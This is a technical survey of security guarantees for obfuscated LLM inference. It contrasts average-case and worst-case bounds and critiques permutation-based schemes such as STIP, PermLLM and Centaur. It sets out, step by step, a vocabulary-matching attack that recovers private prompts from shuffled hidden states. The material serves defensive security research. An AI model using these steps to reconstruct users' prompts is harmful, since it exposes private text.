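# Worst-case and average-case security guarantees for obfuscated neural network computation

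## What is hidden, from whom, and what a guarantee averages over

Obfuscated neural network computation is a group of methods for running a neural network on a machine that the user does not trust. The owner of the input data or of the network disguises the numbers with a secret random transformation that still lets the machine compute with them. This disguise is called obfuscation, and it can cover the input, the intermediate results or the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The key is the set of random choices that determine a particular obfuscation, such as a shuffled order, a rotation or a mask.

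Obfuscation is attractive because it is fast. Cryptography offers stricter tools. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* (Mann, Weinert and colleagues) describes homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on ciphertexts it cannot read, and multi-party computation, in which several parties evaluate a function together without revealing their inputs to one another. Both are slow on large language models. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about eight minutes per generated token for one cryptographic protocol on LLaMA-7B, whereas its own obfuscated models run about as fast as the originals.

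Obfuscation usually lacks a security argument of the same strength. Many designers count the possible keys or bound the leakage averaged over them. A count alone is weak evidence of security. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles because each substitute letter appears as often as the letter it replaces. A property that the secret transformation leaves unchanged is called an invariant, and an attacker who has one need not search the keys. What a bound on average leakage guarantees depends on what the average is taken over.

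### Two settings

In the first setting, a client holds private text and a server has the computing power. In the version Mann and colleagues treat, the client hides its input x from the server, and the server hides its network f from the client. Obfuscation schemes for language models often start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so only the text needs hiding and the adversary can run its own copy of the network. The usual assumption is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it observes. Lin and colleagues assume such a server and list three things it might do: exploit structural weaknesses in an obfuscation method it knows, train a second network to turn disguised data back into text, or count tokens over a long period and match their frequencies. The adversary's view is everything it observes, including transformed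 data, transformed weights and earlier sessions. Damage is commonly measured by the token recovery rate, the share of the original tokens that an attack reconstructs correctly.

In the second setting, a company ships its own network to a customer's phone or computer and wants to keep the weights from the customer. The device usually contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that, by assumption, the device's owner cannot read. TEEs are slow, so an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy multiplications in obfuscated form. In *Amulet* (2025), a scheme of this kind, the owner can observe an obfuscated weight matrix and an obfuscated input at every linear layer. An input that an adversary submits, or causes someone else to process, to learn the key is called a chosen input. The owner can run the network on any chosen input, as often as they like,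 and observe what happens. Companies often build a private model by further training a public one, and *Amulet* lists attacks that exploit the resemblance between the public weights and the obfuscated private ones. A successful attack produces a surrogate model, a copy that performs about as well as the original.

### From text to hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table has one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the row for a token is its embedding. The network's layers then transform these vectors, with each layer working on the output of the one before. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state or an activation.

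Most of the work happens in linear layers. Stack the hidden states of a prompt as the rows of a matrix X, and a linear layer with weight matrix W outputs XW. Between linear layers come non-linear functions, many of which act on each number separately; ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers by zero. Attention is the step at which tokens exchange information. Three linear layers turn X into queries Q, keys K and values V (these keys have nothing to do with secret keys), and the layer computes

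softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head) V,

where d_head is the width of one attention unit and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Servers normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

An attacker can recover much of the input text from hidden states, even though they look like noise to a person. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) summarises the published attacks: trained inverters recover much of the content from embeddings, an iterative method recovers most short texts exactly, and matching hidden states against the vocabulary recovers text from inference run by third parties. An attacker doesn't need to train anything to invert the raw embeddings of an open-weight model, because each one is a row of a public table.

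### A secret matrix that cancels

Many of the disguises rest on one line of algebra. The client picks a secret invertible matrix A, sends XA in place of X, and gives the server A⁻¹W in place of W. The server multiplies the two:

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = X(AA⁻¹)W = XW.

The server computes the exact output without receiving X or W in plain form. For example, let X = (3, 1), let W be a weight column with entries 5 and 2, and let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The true output is 3·5 + 1·2 = 17. The server receives XA = (7, 4) and A⁻¹W, which has entries 3 and −1, and computes 7·3 − 4·1 = 17.

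*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) uses the trick for training on someone else's machine. The data holder multiplies every input by a secret matrix and the first layer's weights by its inverse. Deeper in the network, the scheme secretly reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers, because these operations commute with ReLU and a general matrix does not. Reordering is common in obfuscated models for the same reason.

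The infinite number of invertible matrices protects very little by itself. If W is public and its d rows are linearly independent, the server, which holds M = A⁻¹W, can compute the key directly as A⁻¹ = MWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. If W is secret but an adversary knows d linearly independent inputs and sees their disguised forms, the adversary can write the inputs as the rows of a square matrix X₀ and compute A = X₀⁻¹(X₀A). In the example above, an attacker who submits (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets back (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are the two rows of A. Under key reuse, where several inputs are processed with the same secret transformation, the attacker can then read all the other inputs, including past ones.

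Even an attacker who knows no inputs learns some of the structure of X. Identical rows stay identical, a zero row stays zero, and a row that is the sum of two others remains their sum. When A is orthogonal (a rotation, perhaps with a reflection), it also preserves lengths and angles, since (XA)(XA)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Real schemes add noise, extra dimensions, shuffles or fresh keys to prevent these attacks, so the algebra here does not break them. But it does show that a large key space is not evidence that any of them is secure.

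### Three guarantees

Let V(x, K) be the attacker's view when input x is processed under key K. Let the leakage ℓ(x, K) be an attacker's success at recovering x, or some stated fact about x, from that view, minus the same attacker's success when given the view of an unrelated input. The subtraction removes success that doesn't depend on the view. For example, an attacker who always answers "yes" recovers every prompt that consists of the word "yes" without learning anything from the view.

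The first guarantee averages over everything. With inputs drawn from a distribution D,

(1) E over x from D, E over K, of ℓ(x, K) ≤ ε.

This is an average-case guarantee, a term that also covers bounds with a proof only for typical inputs. (Average-case hardness, in complexity theory, is something else: the difficulty of a computational problem on random instances.) The second takes the input out of the average:

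(2) for every x, E over K of ℓ(x, K) ≤ ε.

Now only the key is random, which makes this a worst-case guarantee, at least for one use of the key. The third is about telling inputs apart and lets the attacker interact. Draw one key and one secret bit b. The attacker submits two inputs, x₀ and x₁, sees the view of x_b, submits another pair in the light of what it saw, and so on, always under the same key, and finally guesses b. The guarantee is that

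(3) for every attacker within the allowed computing power, 2·Pr[the guess is right] − 1 ≤ ε.

Guarantees (2) and (3) differ mainly in the order of their quantifiers. In (2), x is fixed first and the key is then chosen independently of it, whereas in (3) later inputs may depend on the key through the earlier views. For example, a scheme could have 1,000 keys and 1,000 possible inputs, with key k exposing input k and hiding the rest. Each input is exposed under one key in 1,000, so (2) holds with ε = 0.1%. But every key exposes some input, so a client who sends all 1,000 inputs under one key is certain to have one exposed, and an attacker who can test inputs will find it. The maximum over x of the average exposure over K is 0.1%, while the average over K of the maximum over x is 100%.

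Ordinary encryption averages over keys too. The one-time pad adds a random string K to a message M bit by bit, modulo 2, and anyone who knows K can read M. The pad has perfect secrecy because, over the random choice of K, the ciphertext is uniformly distributed whatever M is. It therefore satisfies (2) with ε = 0. It fails (3) if the key is used twice, because adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. Modern ciphers mix fresh randomness or a counter into each encryption, so their keys can be used many times.

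Averaging over keys does not weaken an obfuscation argument, but other things can. A bound may leave out some inputs, or cover only one use of a key that in practice serves a million prompts. It may depend on the secrecy of something the adversary can download, such as the original weights. Or the quantity it bounds may not limit what an attacker can compute. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) acknowledges this last limitation. Its scheme rotates hidden states, which removes direct nearest-neighbour lookup in the original coordinates, but the paper claims no formal cryptographic guarantee. Lin and colleagues likewise aim to protect against "constrained attackers" rather than worst-case ones.

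The size of ε also differs. Cryptographers say a scheme has s bits of security when an attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻ˢ. Common targets are around 128 bits, whereas an advantage of 1% corresponds to fewer than seven bits.

### What a small average permits

If a scheme fully reveals one input in 1,000 and perfectly hides the others, its expected recovery rate is 0.1%. That average would look excellent in a results table, but the users whose inputs are exposed have no protection, and an attacker who can choose inputs will choose from the exposed ones.

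By Markov's inequality, Pr[R ≥ a] ≤ E[R]/a for any nonnegative random variable R and any a > 0. Let R be the share of a prompt's tokens that the attacker recovers, and suppose a proof shows that E[R] ≤ 1%. Then the probability that the attacker recovers at least half the prompt is at most 0.01/0.5 = 2%. Among a million prompts, the attacker could recover exactly half of each of 20,000 prompts and nothing from the rest, and the mean would be exactly 1%. The mean would be the same if the attacker recovered 10,000 prompts in full and nothing from the rest.

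The meaning of the 2% depends on what the bound averages over. If it averages over prompts and keys together, the bad cases may be particular prompts, perhaps short ones or those containing rare names. If it holds for every prompt and averages only over keys, the inequality limits the share of bad keys for each prompt. This is a better guarantee, but failures can still cluster when keys are reused. One client in fifty might draw a bad key that exposes half of everything it sends, while the other forty-nine have nothing exposed. With a bound of 2⁻¹²⁸, the same inequality gives a chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁷ that half a prompt is exposed, which is too small for the distribution of failures to matter.

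### Mutual information

Proofs about leakage often use mutual information. The entropy of a random secret X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), a measure of uncertainty in bits; a secret with 2²⁰ equally likely values has an entropy of 20 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|V) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the view V, averaged over the possible views. The mutual information is the difference:

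I(X; V) = H(X) − H(X|V).

Mutual information is an average over the inputs, the keys and the views. If a scheme exposes one in 1,000 values of a 20-bit secret and gives a blank view for the rest, it leaks 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 bits on average, plus about 0.001 bits because a blank view rules out the exposed values. But when the secret is one of the exposed values, all 20 bits leak. Cuff (2015) similarly observes in *A Stronger Soft-Covering Lemma and Applications* that, in secret communication with very many possible messages, mutual information can be small even if an eavesdropper can tell a few of the messages apart perfectly.

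Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, built a scheme to show that security for random messages does not imply security for every message. Their setting has no key, and the eavesdropper hears a noisier copy of the transmission than the receiver does. They start from any scheme that leaks almost nothing about uniformly random messages and put a block of identical bits in front of each ciphertext. The block is all zeros for the all-zeros message, all ones for the all-ones message, and a repeated random bit for every other message. A random 128-bit message is one of the two special ones with probability 2⁻¹²⁷, so the average leakage barely changes. But an eavesdropper who knows that the message is one of those two can take a majority vote over the block and distinguish them with an advantage of at least one half. The example is artificial, but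 the concern is practical because real messages, such as votes, exam marks or English sentences, are not uniformly random.

Taking the maximum of I(X; V) over all input distributions fixes this. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from secret to view. Bellare and colleagues prove that small capacity is equivalent to near-indistinguishability of any two messages, although converting a bound on one into a bound on the other weakens it. In one direction, the distinguishing advantage is at most √(2 × capacity). A capacity of 0.02 bits would therefore limit the advantage to 0.2, whereas the scheme that leaks 0.02 bits on average allows an advantage of 1. The equivalence assumes that separate uses of the channel are independent. Key reuse violates that assumption, so a bound on single-use capacity gives guarantee (2) but not (3).

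An average-case guarantee sometimes implies a worst-case one. Bellare and colleagues show that if the message enters the ciphertext linearly, apart from the randomness, and the noise affects zeros and ones symmetrically, then the leakage for random messages bounds the leakage for every message distribution. No message is special in such a scheme, so the average and the worst case coincide. Cuff studies a setting with a random codebook in place of a key, where the usual proofs show only that the codebook hides messages well on average. He shows that the chance of failure for any one message is doubly exponentially small in the message length. There are only exponentially many messages, so the chances of failure sum to almost zero, and a single codebook works for all of them. A designer can try the same step to turn an average over keys into a guarantee for every input under the same key, but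 the failure probability per input must be small enough that the sum over all inputs stays small, and 2% is too large.

Mutual information can also be too strict a measure. Bounding it limits what even an attacker with unlimited computing power can learn, which most practical encryption is not designed to do. A public-key ciphertext completely determines its message, so it leaks everything in the information-theoretic sense, and the message is protected only because extracting it takes so much computation. This is why (3) refers to computing power.

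### Differential privacy and its metric version

Differential privacy comes from the study of databases. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

In differential privacy, the probabilities are only over the procedure's own randomness, and the bound holds for every output, however unlikely, and every pair of inputs x and x′ that the definition covers. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that common relaxations ignore events of vanishing probability or weight risks by how likely they are. The best known is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the bound. For a single user's text, the natural form is local differential privacy, in which x and x′ can be any two inputs, as *Concept-Aware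 Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) defines it.

This standard is demanding for an obfuscation scheme. Suppose a client disguises a single vector with a random rotation. Rotation preserves length, so two vectors of different length can never produce the same view. Some outputs therefore have positive probability under one vector and zero under the other, and no finite ε satisfies the definition. Any exact invariant that differs between two inputs has this effect.

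*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) proves that differential privacy bounds mutual information, but that a bound on mutual information does not bound ε. In the paper's first counterexample, one very rare secret behaves differently from all the others. As that secret's probability goes to zero, so does the mutual information, while ε can be arbitrarily large. A bound on capacity does not bound ε either. In the second counterexample, capacity is near zero but ε is unbounded, because differential privacy is defined by a ratio of probabilities, which is sensitive to very unlikely outputs. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) shows that mutual information can still express differential privacy. It limits the information about one record given all the others, for every distribution of the data, and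 proves this condition equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

Local differential privacy for text needs so much noise that the text loses its use. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, proposed a version in which protection depends on distance. With a metric d on the inputs, metric differential privacy requires, for every pair x, x′ and every S,

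Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

A person may not mind revealing that they are in Paris rather than New York, but may well mind revealing where in Paris. A privacy guarantee can reflect this by letting its bound loosen with the distance d between two inputs. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which d is the number of records that differ. The bound holds for every pair of inputs, not just on average, but it gives distant pairs little protection. At ε = 1, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 between inputs at distance 1, and by a factor of at most about 22,000 between inputs at distance 10.

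An ε cannot be interpreted without its metric. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) lists Euclidean distance between word embeddings, Mahalanobis distance between sentence embeddings and earth mover's distance between bags of words among the possible metrics for text, and requires stating the metric and its scale together with ε. If the same embeddings are measured in units ten times smaller, every distance grows tenfold, so the same mechanism has an ε one tenth as large but provides no more protection.

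These definitions handle repeated use well. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy*, note that the metric version keeps two properties of the original: further processing of an output cannot weaken the guarantee, and the budgets of successive releases add up. A hundred releases about the same secret, each at ε = 0.1, have a total budget of at most ε = 10. This sum assumes fresh randomness for each release. If a client adds the same noise vector to every embedding, the server can cancel the noise by subtracting one disguised embedding from another.

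### Who chooses the inputs

A privacy guarantee that averages over inputs can fail even when the data follow the assumed distribution exactly. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives an example with n people, each with d public features and one secret label, all random and equal to +1 or −1. An analyst supplies d weights and receives the weighted sum of the correlations between features and label. If the weights are all ±1 and chosen without knowledge of the data, one person changes the answer by about √d, so an average-case method adds noise of that size. But if the analyst uses one victim's features as the weights, the victim contributes d times their secret label, while everyone else together contributes random scatter of about √(nd). With 100 people and 10,000 features, the victim's contribution has size 10,000, the scatter is about 1,000 and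 the added noise about 100, so the sign of the answer almost certainly reveals the label. The worst-case definition requires noise proportional to d, which would have hidden it. Steinke and Ullman conclude that a distributional assumption in a privacy definition is an assumption about what the adversary knows, and that side information obtained after the data are released can break it.

It is sometimes fair to assume a weaker attacker. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) gives the examples of censuses, phone polls and elections, where nobody can plausibly inject a large share of the records. In a referendum with 100,000 votes that the attacker does not know, the published total can hide an individual's vote without added noise.

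Inference on a customer's device is at the other extreme, because the adversary there supplies every input. The client's setting lies in between. A server does not normally write its clients' prompts, but prompts often contain web pages, e-mails and shared documents that outsiders wrote, and many begin with standard instructions that the server can guess word for word. If a few hundred known tokens are enough to recover a scheme's key, any claim that the scheme is secure must justify the assumption that the server will never have them.

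## Shuffled hidden states: PermLLM, STIP and Centaur

STIP, PermLLM and Centaur, three protocols from 2023 and 2024, let some party compute on hidden states that are shuffled but otherwise in plain form. A permutation matrix π has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix of hidden states X by π on the right reorders its columns, which are the coordinates of each token's vector. Multiplying on the left reorders the rows, which are the tokens. Because ππᵀ is the identity, a permutation cancels like the secret matrix A of the previous section: (Xπ)(πᵀW) = XW.

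### Why a transformer tolerates shuffling

As the previous section noted, a permutation commutes with ReLU, whereas most secret matrices do not. A permutation also commutes with layer normalisation, provided the designer shuffles the learned weights to match. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, neither of which depends on the order of the coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight.

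Attention is harder to protect by shuffling because the server needs the scores QKᵀ. If the same permutation π₁ shuffles the columns of Q and K, it cancels in the product and the server sees the true scores: (Qπ₁)(Kπ₁)ᵀ = Qπ₁π₁ᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ.

Shuffling the tokens instead of the coordinates fails for a different reason. In a model that generates text, each token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and a triangular matrix called the mask enforces this. A server that receives shuffled tokens needs a mask shuffled in the same way, and it can recover the original order by counting the permitted entries in each row, since the first token's row has one, the second token's row has two, and so on. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP), reject token shuffling for this reason and because a prompt of n tokens has only n! orders, which is a small number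 when the prompt is short.

### Who receives the shuffled values

STIP has three parties: a developer who owns the weights, a cloud server that runs the model, and a user. The developer draws a permutation π for the coordinates of the input, a permutation π_c for the output vocabulary, and three more permutations for each layer, then uses them to shuffle the weights. For example, the query weights W_q of layer i become πᵀW_qπ_{i,1}. The server gets the shuffled weights, the user gets π and π_c, and the developer keeps the other permutations. The user looks up the prompt's embeddings X on their own device and sends Xπ to the server, which computes every layer as usual and returns output scores in the order π_c. The server therefore has access to the hidden states of every layer in shuffled order, with the same π for every token and prompt until the developer changes it. It also has access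 to the true attention scores.

In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran three existing reconstruction attacks on unshuffled intermediate results of GPT-2 Large. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, and the attacks' average scores ranged from 75% to 91%. Centaur avoids exposing unshuffled results by using secret sharing, which splits a number x into two random-looking numbers that add up to x, so that neither share reveals anything alone. The developer generates the permutation π and gives it to the client. The client splits its input between the developer and the cloud, and both multiply their shares by shuffled weights. Non-linear functions are slow to compute on shares, so at each of them the developer sends the cloud its share of the shuffled values Xπ. The cloud adds the two shares, applies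 the function to the plain shuffled numbers and splits the result again. With shuffling, the same attacks' average scores ranged from 0.4% to 6.4%.

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides each computation between a model provider and the user, who hold one share each, while a third party prepares random numbers in advance. The provider holds the permutation. At each non-linear function, the user receives the shuffled plaintext and computes the function, and the two parties then undo the shuffle on shares. For functions applied to each number separately, one permutation can shuffle the whole matrix. Softmax and layer normalisation operate on whole rows, so the protocol keeps each row's numbers together, shuffling them within the row and then shuffling the rows. PermLLM generates a token of the six-billion-parameter model ChatGLM-6B in about three seconds, whereas purely cryptographic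 protocols take minutes.

### Counting permutations

All three papers count the permutations an attacker would have to guess from. Zheng and colleagues count h!(n!)^h permutations for the attention scores of h heads over n tokens. Large models have at least 32 heads, so the count is at least 32!, which exceeds 2¹¹⁷, even for a one-token prompt. With 32 heads and ten tokens, it is about 2⁸¹⁵. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the count exceeds 2⁴³²⁵⁰. Yuan and colleagues put the chance of guessing STIP's input permutation at 1/d!, where d is the length of the hidden state, and Luo and colleagues put the chance of a correct guess at about 2⁻¹¹³⁷² for GPT-2 Large.

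These numbers are correct for an attacker who guesses a permutation blindly. But a STIP server that knows one prompt's embeddings X can find π by looking up where each column of X appears in Xπ. Yuan and colleagues point this out, and add that a server could register as a user and receive π. They recommend changing the permutations periodically, in the extreme case after every use, and giving groups of users separate copies of the model. The layer weights stay protected because the developer never shares the other permutations.

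An attacker with no known prompts can still exploit the fact that shuffling reorders a vector's values without changing them. STIP's first activations are embeddings, and in a model such as LLaMA, which adds no position vector to them, each embedding is a row of a fixed table. Anyone with the table can sort the values in every row, sort the values in a shuffled embedding, and look for the match. Every STIP user has a copy of the table, which Yuan and colleagues do not consider sensitive. They argue that STIP avoids this weakness because it shuffles activations and not the original data, but this attack works on shuffled activations.

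Zheng and colleagues also recognized that shuffling preserves the set of values. They wrote that an adversary with exponential computing power could enumerate all possible inputs and compare the resulting sets with the shuffled one. This is a real threat only if the enumeration can be done in less than exponential time.

### The correlation argument

PermLLM's second argument is statistical. Zheng and colleagues write that earlier studies show shuffled vectors are "almost irrelevant of the original vector". They cite PP-Stream, a 2024 system for private neural network inference, and *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 paper shares authors with PermLLM and is also the source of the bound in STIP.

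The 2021 system uses three servers. Two hold shares of the data, and the third receives plaintext at the non-linear functions, with the values shuffled across a whole batch of inputs. Zheng and colleagues measured the leakage with distance correlation. Given samples x₁, …, x_n and their disguised versions y₁, …, y_n, one computes the distance between every pair of x's and between every pair of y's, centres both tables, and correlates them. The population value is zero when x and y are independent and one when y is a rotated copy of x. They chose this measure because an ordinary network layer roughly preserves distances, and they showed on images of handwritten digits that an attacker can therefore find lookalikes of a private image by comparing histograms of distances. They concluded that shuffled activations usually leak less than compressing each input to a single number.

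Yuan and colleagues quote the result as

E over π, A of Corr(x, xAπ) ≤ E over B of Corr(x, xB),

where Corr is the distance correlation, A is a d × d matrix and B is a d × 1 matrix, so that xB is one number. On the left, the expectation runs over a uniformly random permutation and a random A; on the right, over a random B. The entries of A and B are standard normal. The input x is random as well, since distance correlation is a property of a distribution and not of a single vector. The bound therefore averages over keys, over inputs and over the network's weights, for which A stands in. This is weaker than guarantee (1) of the previous section, which at least takes the network as given. A deployed model has one set of trained weights, and in STIP the server holds them in shuffled form.

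The inequality also applies poorly to STIP. The user's first message is Xπ, with no random matrix A. STIP applies the same π to every token, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so the distance correlation between the rows of X and those of Xπ is exactly one, the maximum. Yuan and colleagues measured correlations for embeddings that fall from 0.14 at width 128 to 0.017 at width 8,192, compared with more than 0.6 for a random linear projection. Values this low cannot come from different tokens that were all shuffled with the same π.

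### Rebuilding the prompt one token at a time

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that the enumeration need not be exponential. Their vocabulary-matching attack exploits the same one-directional attention that made the mask a problem. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, the second's depends on the first two tokens, and so on.

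Suppose first that the attacker sees unshuffled hidden states h₁, …, h_N from some layer of a model it can run. It runs the model on each token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and keeps the token whose hidden state at that layer matches h₁. It then tries every possible second token after this one, compares the new hidden states with h₂, and continues token by token until it has recovered the whole prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the attack needs at most V·N runs, whereas trying every whole prompt would take V^N. For Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and a 50-token prompt, these numbers are 12.8 million and about 10²⁷⁰.

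Exact matches are rare because GPUs add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Thomas and colleagues therefore add up the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates (the L1 distance) and accept the first candidate whose distance is below a threshold tuned on 50 prompts. If no candidate is below the threshold, they take the nearest one.

The attack also uses a language model to rank the candidates by how likely each is to come next, so it tests about 100 tokens per position on average instead of half the vocabulary. Storing the attention keys and values for the part of the prompt already recovered makes it about 20 times faster still. Recovering a 50-token prompt takes about two minutes.

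Shuffling requires only a change in the comparison:

- If the protocol shuffled the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with every remaining row and removes a row once it has a match. Only one row can depend on the first token alone, so the rows reveal their own order.
- If it shuffled the coordinates, with a different permutation for each token, the attacker sorts the numbers in both vectors before comparing them.
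- If it shuffled both, as PermLLM does at softmax and layer normalisation, the attacker does both.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with hidden states (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.8, −0.5) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), and the attacker sees (0.4, 0.9, −0.2). The attacker sorts this into (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9). Its L1 distances from the three sorted candidates are 0, 0.7 and 0.9, so the attacker identifies the first token without trying any of the six permutations.

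The attack could still fail if different tokens often produced nearly the same set of values. Thomas and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. For each setting, they used 1,000 web texts that were newer than the models' training data and cut to at most 50 tokens. They counted a prompt as recovered only if every token was correct, which is stricter than measuring the token recovery rate. Without shuffling, the attack recovered every prompt from Gemma and at least 99.7% from Llama. With both tokens and coordinates shuffled, it recovered 99.0% to 99.9% from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer. Most errors in the unshuffled tests came from odd formatting or accidental repetitions such as "the price price", where a wrong token ranked first and passed the threshold. Searching the full vocabulary would avoid these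 errors but require more computation.

STIP and Centaur keep the original weights from the server, but the server can still run candidates through the shuffled weights. It lacks the embedding table, but Thomas and colleagues note that in many models this table is the transpose of the output layer's matrix, which the server holds in shuffled form. In other models, they note, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it processes. STIP also puts the output matrix's vocabulary in the secret order π_c, so matching against that matrix would at first yield the prompt with every token consistently replaced by another. Frequency counts can break this substitution cipher. If the developer started from an open-weight model, as Yuan and colleagues did for both of their services, the public embedding table also helps the server.

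Thomas and colleagues' attack has so far not broken a permutation that can move any number to any row and column of the matrix. PermLLM uses this kind of permutation for functions that act on one number at a time, but it does not protect a protocol that also reveals row-wise shuffles elsewhere. Later sections cover repeated-token tests on PermLLM and on Thomas and colleagues' permutation code, and vocabulary matching against Lin and colleagues' method, AloePri.

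### Why neither argument excludes the attack

The attacker doesn't need to search through the d! possible permutations of a d-dimensional vector, because sorting maps all the shuffled versions to the same list. The attacker's success on a given prompt is therefore essentially the same under every key, and the average key is essentially no safer than the worst. The only remaining uncertainty is about the token, which is at most 18 bits for a vocabulary of 256,000 entries.

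A low correlation does not show that an obfuscation is secure, because it does not measure whether anyone can invert it. If a public table replaces every token number with another in scrambled order, the numbers before and after are almost uncorrelated, yet anyone with the table can undo the replacement. Thomas and colleagues prove more generally that, for any error δ, there are two pairs of random variables such that the pair with the lower distance correlation permits reconstruction to within δ and the pair with the higher one does not.

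They also question the benchmark on the right-hand side of the inequality, a projection to one number. Being safer than this projection is reassuring only if the projection itself is safe, and a single number can easily carry 18 bits. At Llama's width of 4,096, they prove that a projection with standard normal weights keeps two given vectors apart by at least 1/64 of their L1 distance with a probability of about 32%. This result is too weak to guarantee that matching would work on projections, but it is enough to show that nobody has established that matching would fail. They leave the experiment to others.

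Their last objection is that the theorem's inequality treats one embedding at a time, whereas the attack works because each hidden state contains information about all the tokens before it. A relevant bound would have to cover whole prompts after they pass through attention and assume the attacker knows the actual weights.

Luo and colleagues had tested Centaur against real reconstruction attacks, which is better evidence than a correlation. The attacks scored low, but this showed only that existing methods failed. Thomas and colleagues then designed an attack to reverse permutations of a language model's hidden states, the first they know of, and it succeeded.

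### Adding noise

Vocabulary matching works only if the attacker's candidate run comes close to the real one, so one defence is to disturb the real run. Thomas and colleagues tested three disturbances on Gemma-2-2B-IT: adding random noise to the input embeddings, putting a random vector in front of the prompt, and quantizing the model, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. The table gives the average ROUGE-L score over 1,000 prompts at the layer where the attack did best, where 1.00 is a perfect copy. The "model quality" column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a general ability test, relative to the undisturbed model.

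| Disturbance | Model quality | No shuffle | Tokens shuffled | Coordinates shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 101.4% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.8% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random vector in front | 102.9% | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 97.6% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
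| Quantization to 4 bits | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Neither noise alone nor quantization, with or without a shuffle, does much to stop the attack. But shuffling together with noise of 0.01 reduced the attack's score to 0.07 without measurably reducing quality (the scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation). Thomas and colleagues call this a possible repair for STIP and Centaur, but warn that an extension of the attack might still succeed. The warning is justified because the attack in the table was designed for rounding errors, not deliberate noise, and an average over ordinary web text does not show how much of the worst prompt leaked. If each run uses fresh noise but the same permutation, a server that sees the same prompt repeatedly could also average the noise away.

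### When the shuffled values go to the user

Zheng and colleagues already answer the enumeration attack in the PermLLM paper by sending the shuffled values to the user instead of the model provider. This is a sound defence of the prompt because the user wrote it and learns nothing by recovering it. The user in PermLLM also lacks the weights needed to test candidates.

Thomas and colleagues still count PermLLM among the schemes they break. They argue that any party that receives the values at softmax or layer normalisation can apply the attack. They consider a user who lacks the hardware for inference and relies on outside parties. If such a user rents a server to play the user's part in PermLLM, and that server can run the model, the reply no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to the 2021 system, where the shuffled plaintext goes to a third server.

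The reply also depends on the provider learning nothing from its own share. During each shuffle, the user sends the provider a share masked by random numbers from the third party. If the provider and the third party collude, they can remove the mask and read the unshuffled activations. To run faster on GPUs, PermLLM can also use ordinary real numbers as shares, with masks about 100 times as large as the values. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that masks of limited size hide a value well but not perfectly.

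Because the user receives the shuffled values, the permutation has to protect the provider's weights rather than the user's prompt. The user can choose inputs and see shuffled activations that depend on those weights. Zheng and colleagues also shuffle the output scores, because unshuffled scores from several queries would reveal information about the word embeddings. Their remaining support for the claim that the weights are protected from the user is the number of possible permutations and the correlation studies. They give no bound on what a user could learn about the model after many chosen prompts, and they name the non-standard security assumption for permutations as their main limitation.

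### Cascade: splitting the tokens

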